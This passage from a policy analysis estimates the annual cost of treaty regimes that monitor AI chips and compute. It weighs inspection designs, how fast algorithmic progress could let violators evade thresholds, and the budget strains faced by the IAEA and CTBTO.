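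The extended design adds a chip registry and American and Chinese searches for undeclared sites. For every AI chip sold from now on, it also adds location checks, tamper-evident enclosures and taps on the outside links of each site. Inspectors live at the chip factories, because the registry doesn't work if a factory can make chips off the books. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) suggests metering the chip-making machines, checking the materials a factory buys, and monitoring its gates. The estimate assumes 20 factories.

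The comprehensive design enforces MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents everywhere. It puts devices on all 33 million AI chips, old and new, and at the high end it also taps the links between chips.

### The estimate

All figures are in millions of dollars a year, and rounding explains small differences in the totals.

| Part | Narrow, today | Narrow, with AI | Extended, today | Extended, with AI | Comprehensive, today | Comprehensive, with AI |
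|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 37–680 | 22–410 | 170–1,200 | 100–720 | 440–3,000 | 260–1,800 |
| Instruments | 0 | 0 | 170–1,300 | 140–1,100 | 430–12,000 | 350–9,500 |
| Satellites and intelligence | 6–26 | 5–21 | 250–2,400 | 200–1,900 | 1,000–4,600 | 830–3,700 |
| Trade and finance | 0 | 0 | 150–730 | 110–510 | 310–1,500 | 210–1,000 |
| Headquarters | 9–160 | 5–100 | 50–350 | 30–210 | 130–1,300 | 80–780 |
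| Burden on chip owners | 35–440 | 24–320 | 220–2,300 | 210–2,200 | 910–7,700 | 850–6,900 |
| **Total** | **90–1,300** | **56–850** | **1,000–8,300** | **780–6,700** | **3,200–30,000** | **2,600–24,000** |

The low total applies only if every uncertain item turns out cheap, and the high total only if every one turns out expensive. Neither is likely. With ranges this wide, the geometric mean (the square root of low times high) is a reasonable middle estimate. It is $340 million for the narrow design, $2.9 billion for the extended one and $9.8 billion for the comprehensive one. With AI savings, these fall to about $220 million, $2.3 billion and $7.8 billion.

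### The extended design, line by line

| Item | Low, $ million | High, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 120 largest campuses | 2,400 field days × $15,300 = 37 | 120 resident teams × $5.7 million = 680 |
| 20 chip factories | 20 teams × $5.7 million = 114 | 20 × $25 million = 500 |
| 20 challenge inspections | 1,000 field days × $15,300 = 15 | 15 |
| Devices on 13 million new chips | × $13 = 169 | × $101 = 1,313 |
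| American and Chinese searches | 2 × $120 million = 240 | 2 × $1.2 billion = 2,400 |
| Commercial satellite pictures | 6 | 36 |
| Registry office and transfer reports | 100 + 50 = 150 | 100 + 260 = 360 |
| Extra export enforcement | 0 | 2 × $179 million = 358 |
| Payment screening | 3 | 15 |
| Headquarters | 48 | 352 |
| Owners' paperwork and escorts | 120 × $200,000 = 24 | 120 × $2.2 million = 264 |
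| Interruptions at the largest campuses | 0.006% of $175 billion = 11 | 0.1% of $175 billion = 175 |
| Re-running samples on new chips | 0.1% of $188 billion = 188 | 1% of $188 billion = 1,875 |
| **Total** | **1,005** | **8,343** |

At the low end, inspectors spend 20 days a year at each campus, as in Belfield's spot checks. At the high end, each campus has a resident team of 22. The high figure for factories is the bottom of the Cold War range for monitoring a missile factory's gate.

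Headquarters costs are 24 per cent of spending on inspectors, the same ratio as at the IAEA, plus an assumed 5 per cent of spending on devices to cover the work of buying and testing them.

The paperwork figures come from Curl (2024), *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*. He assumes that an AI audit costs a company about $200,000, and reports that listed American companies spend an average of $2.2 million a year complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law on financial reporting. Applying these per-company figures to each campus probably overstates the cost for owners with many campuses.

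The lost computing time is valued through depreciation. An H100-equivalent loses about $7,800 of its value each year, so the 22.4 million in the largest campuses lose $175 billion, and the 24 million that started running in 2026 lose $188 billion. The share of 0.006 per cent is Baker's. He supposes that a serious violation needs 10,000 chips for a year, in which case inspectors who want a 90 per cent chance of finding it must check 0.023 per cent of all chips annually. If each check puts 100 chips out of use for a day, the loss is

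0.023% × 100 / 365 = 0.006%

The high figure of 0.1 per cent is equivalent to the whole campus standing idle for about nine hours a year.

### How the comprehensive design differs

The low estimate assumes that small owners move their chips into shared halls. Inspectors then cover 5,200 sites, most of them for only three days a year, and spend a total of 20,300 days in the field. In the high estimate, the small owners keep their chips where they are, so inspectors have 30,000 sites to visit, and the largest campuses also have resident teams.

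Devices cost $13 to $351 per chip, and the upper figure includes taps on internal links. The upper total for instruments exceeds the earlier worldwide figure of $9 billion because this count uses physical chips instead of H100-equivalents.

Intelligence services would have to look for clusters that satellites cannot detect, so the low figure for their work is the middle estimate for the American search, doubled to include China's. The high figure is a quarter of what the United States spends on countering illicit weapons, also doubled. Trade enforcement costs twice as much as in the extended design, assuming that small resellers and second-hand sales take up a lot of agents' time.

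Owners lose 0.25 to 1.9 per cent of their computing power. The upper figure combines 1 per cent for re-running samples and 0.9 per cent for racks that stand idle after a repair until an inspector can reseal them. Paperwork costs each smaller site $20,000 to $50,000 a year.

### How much AI takes off the bill

In the AI columns, the assumed cost of inspectors and headquarters is 60 per cent of the cost without AI, as in the earlier middle estimate for inspections. The assumed share is 82 per cent for instruments, 80 per cent for intelligence, and 70 per cent for trade and finance. AI also cuts the owners' paperwork nearly in half, but it does not reduce the computing time that monitoring uses.

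The narrow design becomes about 35 per cent cheaper and the two bigger designs about 20 per cent cheaper. Inspection is mostly office work, much of which AI can do, but the bigger designs spend most of their money on hardware, informants and lost computing.

Even these savings may not lower what governments pay, because an inspectorate can put them back into its work. By mid-2025, the IAEA had applied a revised method of planning inspections to 45 states, but this had very little effect on the total number of field visits.

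### The assumptions that matter most

The annual cost depends most on the size of the smallest cluster the rules cover. Going from the narrow design to the comprehensive one multiplies the middle estimate by 29. Negotiators would set that threshold based on how much computing power they thought was dangerous.

The next largest effect comes from the cost of monitoring each chip, which includes the price of the devices and the computing they use up. In the extended design, devices and re-running account for $2.8 billion of the $7.3 billion gap between the low and high totals. In the comprehensive design, taps on internal links alone could cost $8.3 billion, more than a quarter of the high total. This is one of the least certain figures in the table.

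Intelligence accounts for another $2.2 billion of the gap. Charging the regime for a share of existing intelligence spending, as well as for the additional spending, would add $3.6 billion to the middle cost of the two searches, which is more than the middle estimate for the entire extended design.

By comparison, inspectors' pay has little effect on the total. Paying the monitoring body's staff 50 per cent more than the IAEA does would raise the total for the extended design by only 5 or 6 per cent. If the United States and China each insisted on its own resident team at every large campus, the second set of teams would add as much as $680 million, or 8 per cent of the high total.

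### Comparison with published estimates

Curl reviewed the budgets of 20 international organisations and estimated that an organisation enforcing AI standards would cost about $50 million to $500 million a year. In the narrow design, inspectors, satellite images and headquarters cost between $50 million and $870 million. Both estimates rely on the IAEA, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

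Curl's figure is also only the organisation's own budget. It excludes what member states would spend on intelligence and what companies would lose, which make up much of the extended design's cost. An upper limit of $500 million would probably be far too low for a regime that also searched for secret sites.

Baker concluded that chip inspections would cost less than nuclear inspections or roughly the same, which he defined as less than ten times as much. The narrow design fits that conclusion, since its middle estimate of $340 million is not far above the roughly $270 million the IAEA spends on safeguards. But Baker counted only the direct costs of inspection. The extended and comprehensive designs are expensive because of the costs of manufacturing and running the chip mechanisms, which he thought research might bring down to an acceptable level.

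Baker's nuclear figures also suggest that the IAEA's budget understates the cost of nuclear inspection. He assumes that an average nuclear plant loses two days of production a year to inspections. Nuclear energy sales are about 0.4 per cent of world output, so the loss is about 0.002 per cent of world output, or $2.6 billion at today's level. That is roughly ten times what the IAEA spends. The two days are a guess, but even a tenth of that downtime would cost about as much as the IAEA's spending.

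The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a much larger number in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he considers what it would take to stop individuals from using some future technology to cause mass destruction. He imagines everyone on Earth wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while AI watches the recordings and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. If this cost about $140 per person per year, he writes, the total would be less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

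The system's cost as a share of world GDP depends on how one measures GDP. At $140 per person, it would have cost $1.08 trillion in 2019, when there were about 7.7 billion people. That would have been 1.2 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates (about $88 trillion), or 0.8 per cent after adjusting for price differences between countries (roughly $135 trillion). With 8.3 billion people and a world GDP of about $120 trillion at market rates, the cost would now be $1.16 trillion, or just under 1 per cent.

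The $140 is a hypothetical price that would make the system affordable, and Bostrom does not derive it from the cost of devices, data links and staff. At $20,000 a year per officer, it would pay for only one officer for every 143 people, with nothing left for the devices.

Bostrom's total is more than 2,000 times Curl's upper figure and nearly 120 times the middle estimate for the comprehensive design. Most of that difference comes from monitoring people instead of chips, because the world has about 250 people for every AI chip. Monitoring 33 million chips at Bostrom's per-person cost of $140 a year would come to $4.6 billion, well within the range for the comprehensive design. The middle estimate for that design is higher, at about $300 per chip.

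The estimates also differ in whose spending they include. Curl counts one organisation's budget and Baker mainly counts interruptions, while Bostrom estimates the cost of a system that would also do much of the world's police work. He expects that system to pay for itself by preventing ordinary crime, but monitoring AI chips would bring few such savings.

### Shares of data-centre spending and world output

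These percentages use $700 billion for this year's spending on AI data centres and $120 trillion for world output.

| Design | Share of data-centre spending | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, today | 0.01–0.19% | 0.0001–0.001% |
| Narrow, with AI | 0.01–0.12% | 0.00005–0.0007% |
| Extended, today | 0.14–1.2% | 0.0008–0.007% |
| Extended, with AI | 0.11–1.0% | 0.0007–0.006% |
| Comprehensive, today | 0.5–4.2% | 0.003–0.025% |
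| Comprehensive, with AI | 0.4–3.4% | 0.002–0.020% |

The world could afford any of these versions. Even the most expensive costs less than a third of what American intelligence agencies received in 2025. The AI industry would notice the high comprehensive estimate, which comes to about $4 for every $100 spent on data centres. The burden would fall hardest on small owners, who would have to do the paperwork for clusters that bring in little money.

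### What the table leaves out

The table assumes that the devices work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that owners could probably get around both chip-based and external devices until researchers make substantial progress. That research is a one-time cost, but if it failed, a regime would need more inspectors and informants every year. The paper also describes whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as relatively simple options that would be ready sooner. They would add little to the bill, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state.

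Lost innovation could easily be the largest cost left out of the table. Aside from the innovation a ban itself would prevent, monitoring could slow permitted work, for example if a start-up had to wait months for space in an approved hall. If such delays reduced world output by 0.1 per cent, they would cost $120 billion a year, four times the highest total in the table.

Inspectors and devices would also create new ways to steal secrets. If monitoring added a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody would steal a model worth $10 billion, the expected loss would be $100 million a year, more than the low estimate for the whole narrow design.

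Abuse of power is harder to price. A government that could see what every large cluster was doing might use the information against competitors or critics, and a device that could switch chips off would be a weapon. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends limiting monitoring to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The comprehensive design would remove the first protection because it also covers universities and hospitals. Bostrom, who sees a strong case for surveillance if technology becomes dangerous enough, accepts that even a system kept on standby might make oppression more likely.

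The table also excludes the cost of war. If enforcing the rules carried a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a conflict that cost 1 per cent of world output, the expected loss would be $1.2 billion a year, before counting any deaths. A regime that both sides trusted might instead make war less likely and save money on an arms race. Bostrom puts the world's spending on nuclear weapons during the Cold War at well over $10 trillion, which would pay for the comprehensive design for about a thousand years at its middle estimate.

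## Whether monitoring costs would outpace or lag evasion

The cost estimates so far cover the chips and sites of late 2026. A permanent regime would have to adapt as the world adds more chips every year and projects need fewer of them to reach a given capability. AI also makes some of the monitor's work cheaper. Whether the annual cost rises or falls depends on which of these changes is fastest.

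### How fast the compute for a fixed capability falls

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress, or improvement in training methods, by how much the compute needed to train a model to a given level falls each year. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) produced the best-known estimate, a fall of two-thirds each year, by studying language models from 2012 to 2023. Their estimate covers pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, but not post-training, in which developers teach it to follow instructions and reason through problems.

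Newer estimates include some post-training and are mostly higher. One way to make them is to pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and measure how quickly the compute needed fell. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) did this for models from 2023 to 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) mainly fitted an equation linking compute, release date and ability across many models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), by Anson Ho, reviewed the evidence and gave his best guess.

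| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5–64 | Equation, pre-training only |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 2–50 | Equation |
| The same, as a cross-check | 10-fold | 2–400 | Lines through the most efficient models |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold measured, 20-fold expected | 2–200 | Lines through the most efficient models |
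| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2–50 | Judgement, all training |

The calculations below use 10-fold as the middle case, with 3-fold and 60-fold as the alternatives.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Companies rarely disclose how much compute they used, so each trend line may run through only a handful of models, and a single model can change the result. Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many tests of ability into one score. Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 148 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Grok 4, which xAI had released less than seven months earlier, scored 147 with roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Between those two models, the compute used to reach a similar score fell 86-fold. But OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 with about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the fall from GPT-5 to Kimi K2.5 is only 11-fold. Epoch AI labels the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative.

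One critic raised a similar objection in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, arguing that some companies had used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods. The author removed the two suspect models and reran the analysis. The weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic still expected the compute needed for a particular score to fall about 13-fold over the following year, so they disagreed more about the method than about future progress.

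Some of the estimates also measure catch-up progress, which is how quickly other developers can repeat an achievement with less compute, while others measure frontier progress, which is how much improved methods help the leaders achieve something new. Catching up is easier, partly because developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. In an early case mentioned in Epoch AI's review, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the original model's abilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. A monitor should worry mostly about catch-up progress, since a violator could learn from existing models.

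Some of the measured progress is probably not real, because developers increasingly train models with the standard tests in mind, and recent models use more computing power to answer questions, which the training figures leave out. The equations also tend to assume that every company has equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, argues that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

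*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) points out that three separate sources put algorithmic progress at three- to fourfold a year. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive and another measures the cost of running models rather than training them.

### What a dollar of chips buys

Epoch AI divides the total peak performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars. This performance per dollar has grown about 49 per cent a year since 2023, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66 per cent. It grew only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

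These figures come from specification sheets, and real performance depends on the software and the job. They also price Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, which makes the chips look like better value than they would be for an outside buyer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives an older figure of about 30 per cent a year, which is probably too low for the last two years.

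If algorithms became ten times more efficient each year and chip performance per dollar rose by 49 per cent, a fixed capability would become about 15 times cheaper each year. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents costs about $3.1 billion at the 2025 price. Chips for the same project would cost about $210 million after one year and $14 million after two. If algorithmic efficiency only tripled each year, they would still cost about $155 million after two years. At $14 million, a secret project would be affordable for a great many organisations, rather than the few that can spend $3 billion.

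### How far open-weight models trail

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model without training it again, so limits on training don't stop its spread. The delay between the best closed models and equally good open ones therefore measures how long only a few companies have a capability.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a closed model first reached the same score on a combined index. On 3 December, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. The gap grew because no better open model appeared in the meantime, so the measured lag depends on the date of measurement.

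How far open models lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on general ability between January and May 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found 4.4 months using the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports a longer lag for hacking and computer security. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on private tests. Private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can't train for questions they haven't seen.

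All of these comparisons use released models, so the lag is longer if the leading companies hold back their best models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

The lags are roughly what fast algorithmic progress would produce. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves about every 3.6 months, so a company could match the leader's level four months later with a little under half the compute the leader used.

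### How efficiency helps both small and large developers

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, combine better chips and better algorithms into one quantity, the performance a developer gets for its spending on training. If a developer invests i dollars, performance is

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h turns dollars into operations and f_a turns operations into performance. Both functions improve over time, with two results.

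Pilz and colleagues describe two effects. The first is the access effect: a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The second is the performance effect: the same money buys better performance. Together, these effects let small developers reach last year's frontier while large developers move on to a new one.

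Large developers should therefore discover dangerous capabilities first, and governments would have some time to prepare before those capabilities spread. These developers could use their better models for defence, for example to find security flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. They have also widened their lead by spending more. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

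Pilz and colleagues describe limits to this argument. Followers catch up if performance stops improving or if further gains stop being useful, and they catch up at once if a leader publishes its model. In some fields, a better model may be no defence. For example, an excellent model might fail to find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one had designed.

A treaty limit on training would slow the monitor's opponents but give up some of the monitor's lead. Much like a performance ceiling, it would hold back the largest developers while the access effect kept helping everyone else, so the gap between the best legal model and the best one a violator could train would shrink. A monopolist would avoid this problem by continuing to improve its own models. But its research would also make training cheaper for anyone who learned of the methods, so it would have to improve them faster to keep its lead.

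### A model of the monitor's workload

For 95 per cent detection, inspectors need about 3N/d random checks, where N is the number of chips in the stock and d is the number a violation involves. Suppose the stock grows by a factor G each year while the number of chips a forbidden project needs shrinks by a factor A. The number of checks then grows by G × A. If automation also makes each check s times cheaper every year,

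next year's spending = this year's spending × G × A / s

Spending falls only if s is greater than G × A.

The stock of physical chips grows about 1.6-fold a year. A fixed project needs fewer chips because algorithms improve and each new chip does about 1.6 times as much work. With tenfold algorithmic progress, A is therefore 16, and multiplying it by the stock's growth gives about 26. Counting in H100-equivalents gives the same result, because the stock then grows 2.6-fold and only better algorithms shrink the project.

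A forbidden project that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would use about 40,000 recent chips, hidden among the world's 33 million. Inspectors would have to check about 2,500 chips in each round. Monthly rounds would require 30,000 checks a year and cost $30 million at the earlier price of $1,000 per check.

| Algorithmic progress a year | Growth in checks a year | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Yearly fall in cost per check that would keep spending level |
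|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.8-fold | $230 million | $1.8 billion | 87% |
| 10-fold | 26-fold | $780 million | $20 billion | 96% |
| 60-fold | 156-fold | $4.7 billion | $730 billion | 99.4% |

AI can't make physical inspections cheaper at anything like these rates. On the earlier middle estimate, 56 per cent of an inspectorate's costs would remain even if AI did its share of the work for free. Growth in the number of checks would use up the saving in about three and a half months with threefold progress, and in about two months with tenfold progress.

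Checks that need no visit could keep up better. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of getting a given level of performance from AI falls 5- to 10-fold a year. If AI could do the entire check by reading logs and signals, this price decline would roughly match the growth in checks under threefold progress, but would be far too small under tenfold progress.

### Where the growth stops

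The number of checks in each round can't exceed the number of chips. The sample covers almost the whole stock once a project needs only about three chips, which would happen after roughly three and a half years if A is 16. Checking all of today's 33 million chips by hand every month would cost about $400 billion a year, more than half of what the world spends on AI data centres.

A sensible regime would abandon manual sampling long before that and put devices on every chip. The comprehensive design budgets $13 to $351 per chip per year for these devices, with a geometric midpoint of $68, or $2.2 billion a year for the current stock. The devices become cheaper than sampling after about a year and a half with tenfold progress, nearly three years with threefold progress, and less than a year with 60-fold progress.

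After the switch, spending grows with the number of chips and no longer depends on algorithms. If the number of chips keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, the devices would cost about $23 billion in five years, up from $2.2 billion now. Owners would have about ten times as many chips, so the cost per chip would be the same. If the price of the devices fell by about 38 per cent a year, spending would not grow.

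Site visits grow more slowly than chip checks. By the earlier estimates, lowering the threshold from 100,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents roughly quadruples the number of sites but less than doubles the cost of visiting them.

No similar limit applies to the cost of searching for unregistered chips.

### The case that evasion outruns the monitor

A fixed limit on training compute weakens every year as training becomes more efficient. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, used almost six times the compute that MIRI's draft would allow. If efficiency has improved tenfold a year since then, a developer could have trained an equally capable model within the limit by about November 2026. If it has improved threefold a year, this would become possible in the second half of 2027.

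In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) concludes that thresholds would have to fall as training became more efficient. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, MIRI's draft would have to lower the threshold for its ban from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP within two years to hold capability constant. Sixteen H100s can reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, so the draft's limit on undeclared clusters would have to fall too. If efficiency improved threefold a year, it would take about four years to reach that point.

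Undeclared sites get harder to find at the same pace. Satellites can usually find a project using 100,000 H100-equivalents but usually miss one using fewer than 10,000. A project could shrink from the larger size to the smaller in about a year if progress is tenfold a year, or about two years if it is threefold.

Chips already missing from the records also become more useful. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If that stock stayed constant, it could support about 6 projects of 100,000 H100-equivalents each, or 66 projects of the same capability after one year of tenfold progress. Most smuggled chips presumably do ordinary commercial work, and their owners would have no reason to pool them. Still, evasion capacity would grow even if the regime stopped all further smuggling.

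Progress could also speed up if AI takes over research on algorithms, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns may happen relatively early. Barnett would allow existing AI systems to keep running, as long as they were not dangerous themselves or able to help build dangerous ones. If some of them turned out to be good researchers, rules aimed at human scientists would do much less to slow progress. But a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* argues that the difficulty of dividing up and recombining the work of millions of virtual researchers could hold them back.

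A single failure could permanently raise the regime's costs. Barnett points out that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If someone trained a dangerous model and copies spread, a violation would from then on require only a handful of chips, and the monitor would have to watch every cluster able to run the model.

### The case that the monitor keeps ahead

The monitor would normally have better AI than the people it was looking for. If its governments gave it the newest closed models while violators used open ones, it would be three to seven months ahead on most measures. This would be a modest advantage, since AI prices are falling 5- to 10-fold a year and a four-month lead therefore roughly halves the cost of a given task.

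The larger advantage of the governments behind a treaty is quantity. They would have most of the world's chips within their borders and could run far more copies of a model than any hidden project could. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If those rates continued, the share of the world's compute that AI agents would need to watch the rest would fall by about 43 per cent a year.

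Concentrated production matters more than clever software because it lets the regime register each chip at the factory instead of having to find it later. Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold. MIRI recommends tracking chips rather than data centres for a similar reason, and because many data centres don't train AI. A registry's cost depends on how many chips the factories make, so it wouldn't rise just because a violator needed fewer of them.

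The regime might also slow growth in both G and A. Developers buy many of their chips to train larger models, so a ban on larger models would presumably reduce demand. But running existing models also takes a lot of chips, and the stock could keep growing for years if the treaty left this legal.

The effect on algorithms is harder to judge but matters a lot. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the measured progress came from training larger models and would not have happened otherwise. It found that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than the older LSTM to do equally well at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 came from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and from a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Forethought's *Notes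 on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls improvements like these scale-dependent, because their value changes with the amount of compute.

If that is right, a limit on training runs would stop the largest projects and also deny developers the gains that appear only at larger scales, while small projects would benefit less than the averages imply. In its review, Epoch AI calculates that the study's result implies progress of about 2.2-fold a year for runs of 10²³ FLOP. At that rate, checks would grow 5.8-fold a year if the stock kept growing at its present pace, and 2.2-fold if the regime froze the stock.

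The evidence is limited because the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the result for 10²³ extends the trend by five orders of magnitude. Better data has also contributed to progress, and it may not require larger training runs. According to Epoch AI's review, models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which casts some doubt on the idea that scale explains nearly all progress.

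Barnett would add direct restrictions on research, and thinks some would be necessary to hold back progress for more than a few months. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to recruit them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. Inspectors could also interview researchers regularly about their work. But a state may refuse to open a classified laboratory whether or not it is breaking the rules. Restrictions could slow algorithmic progress but not reverse it, because researchers would still know what they had already discovered.

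Slower AI progress would also slow the fall in the cost of each inspection, because much of the research that makes dangerous training cheaper also makes AI inspectors cheaper. A regime that froze AI progress would have fewer checks to pay for but could expect smaller savings on each one. If other research stopped, inspection costs could not be counted on to keep falling 5- to 10-fold a year.

### How long the rates would have to last

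The table shows how long it would take before a single H100 could do the work of 100,000 in the same time.

| Algorithmic progress a year | Years until one H100 is enough |
|---|---|
| 60-fold | 3 |
| 10-fold | 5 |
| 3-fold | 10 |
| 2.2-fold | 15 |
| 1.5-fold | 28 |
| 1.1-fold | 121 |

The fastest rates can't continue for long. After ten years of tenfold annual progress, a training run that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10¹⁶, which one H100 can perform in about ten seconds. Training a model like today's best in that time seems very implausible. Ten years of threefold annual progress would cut the same run to about 20 days on one H100, which seems optimistic but not obviously absurd.

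However, five years at the tenfold rate, rather than decades, would be enough for evasion to outpace monitoring. People who expect this outcome have to assume that gains measured on large models carry over to much smaller training runs, and that progress stays fast after governments have banned the largest experiments. The research on scale gives some reason to doubt both assumptions.

The argument that monitoring would keep up with evasion requires its assumptions to hold for as long as the regime lasts. If research restrictions cut progress to 1.5-fold a year and the chip stock stopped growing, the number of checks would still grow by half every year. Unless each check became cheaper, the $30 million programme would cost about $1.7 billion after ten years, which would still be affordable. But after 28 years a single chip would be enough to evade the regime, and MIRI expects its restrictions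 to last for decades. To last a century, the regime would have to hold progress to little more than 10 per cent a year.

These dates depend more on the rate of progress than on the starting point. If the first truly dangerous system needed a hundred times as much compute as the project in the table, the monitor would gain two years with tenfold annual progress and about four with threefold.

Cost is therefore unlikely to defeat the monitoring regime. Once every registered chip has a device, the cost rises and falls with chip production, and buyers of chips worth tens of thousands of dollars each can afford $68 a year per chip. The greater danger is that the regime would monitor the wrong hardware. MIRI expects that states will eventually have to widen the definition of AI compute, and Barnett thinks control of compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough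 to train a dangerous model. The regime would then have to cover hundreds of millions of computers in homes and offices, at $68 or more a year each, and few of their owners would accept an inspection.

Chip production would also have to stay concentrated. Barnett thinks a simpler way of making AI chips is unlikely to emerge in the near term, because new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. A ten-year agreement would probably end well before such a process matured, but a permanent one would have to keep working even if one eventually did.

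## Whether the money could be kept up for decades

A permanent regime needs governments to approve its budget every year or two and then to pay. The IAEA and the CTBTO have depended on such decisions for decades. Both are short of money now, although they cost very little compared with national budgets.

### Frozen budgets

The IAEA first proposed a 2026–2027 budget that would rise only in line with prices (zero real growth). Its members agreed instead to keep the cash figure at its 2025 level (zero nominal growth). The IAEA puts the reduction at 3.8 per cent a year, or €51.0 million over the two years. That is about €17 million in 2026 and €34 million in 2027, when two years of price rises will have gone uncovered. Even the original proposal included no money for extra work, although the agency has gained 20 member states in ten years and has more nuclear material to check each year.

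The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026) warned that repeated budget freezes amount to real cuts and cannot continue without affecting the IAEA's work. The EU supported the frozen budget for 2027 anyway, for the sake of consensus. Governments see the saving immediately, but a violation that inspectors miss may not come to light for years.

| Yearly rise in prices | Real value of a frozen budget after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
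|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 67% | 55% |
| 3.8% | 69% | 47% | 33% |

Governments would probably grant an occasional increase, as the IAEA's members did in 2023 to offset part of a burst of inflation. But a budget freeze would strain a compute-monitoring regime much sooner than it would the IAEA. If the number of chips kept growing 1.6-fold a year, the money available per chip would halve in about 18 months, even with no inflation.

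The CTBTO's members also kept its budget flat for 2026–2027, with no increase for inflation, just as many of its stations need new equipment. To help fill the gap, they gave up $12.4 million of a surplus from 2022–2023, of which $9.9 million went to maintaining the monitoring network, according to the CTBTO. That was a one-time source of money for upkeep the stations need every year.

### Unpaid contributions

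Approved budgets don't always arrive in full. In May 2026, the IAEA's members owed it €124.2 million in regular contributions. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026) called the increase unprecedented. The debt was nearly a third of the contributions due for 2025, and equal to more than three months of the agency's regular budget. The IAEA wants to enlarge its cash reserve, but only to one month's budget, or about €37 million.

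The CTBTO had collected about 84 per cent of its 2025 contributions by the end of the year, down from about 95 per cent in 2024. Only 104 of its 187 member states had paid in full. The shortfall was about $24 million, nearly twice the surplus that members had given up.

Some of this money will arrive late. The IAEA ran short of cash in 2023 and recovered in 2024 after members paid. A compute inspectorate with resident teams would be less able to wait for late payments, because a team that went home for three months would leave its campus unwatched. The risk would be greatest under MIRI's draft, because the monitoring body would lose up to half its income if either of the two initial contributors stopped paying.

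American critics already object to paying for the test-ban network. The United States contributes about $29 million a year, roughly a fifth of the CTBTO's budget, without having ratified the treaty. The Pentagon also pays for the monitoring stations on American soil. DiNanno calls this double billing in *America Needs to Rethink Its Commitments to the CTBTO*, a report for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. He wants the CTBTO to cover most of the cost of those stations. He also complains that China often blocks data from its stations, and that a Russian station shut down after a failed missile test in 2019. Some members of Congress have insisted that American money go only to the monitoring system, not to overheads in Vienna.

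DiNanno himself calls the American contribution relatively small and notes that one B-21 bomber costs $700 million, enough to pay it for 24 years. His main objection is that the treaty hasn't restrained America's rivals. A regime for monitoring compute, however little it cost, would face the same complaint whenever one side suspected the other of cheating.

### Inspectors without access in Iran

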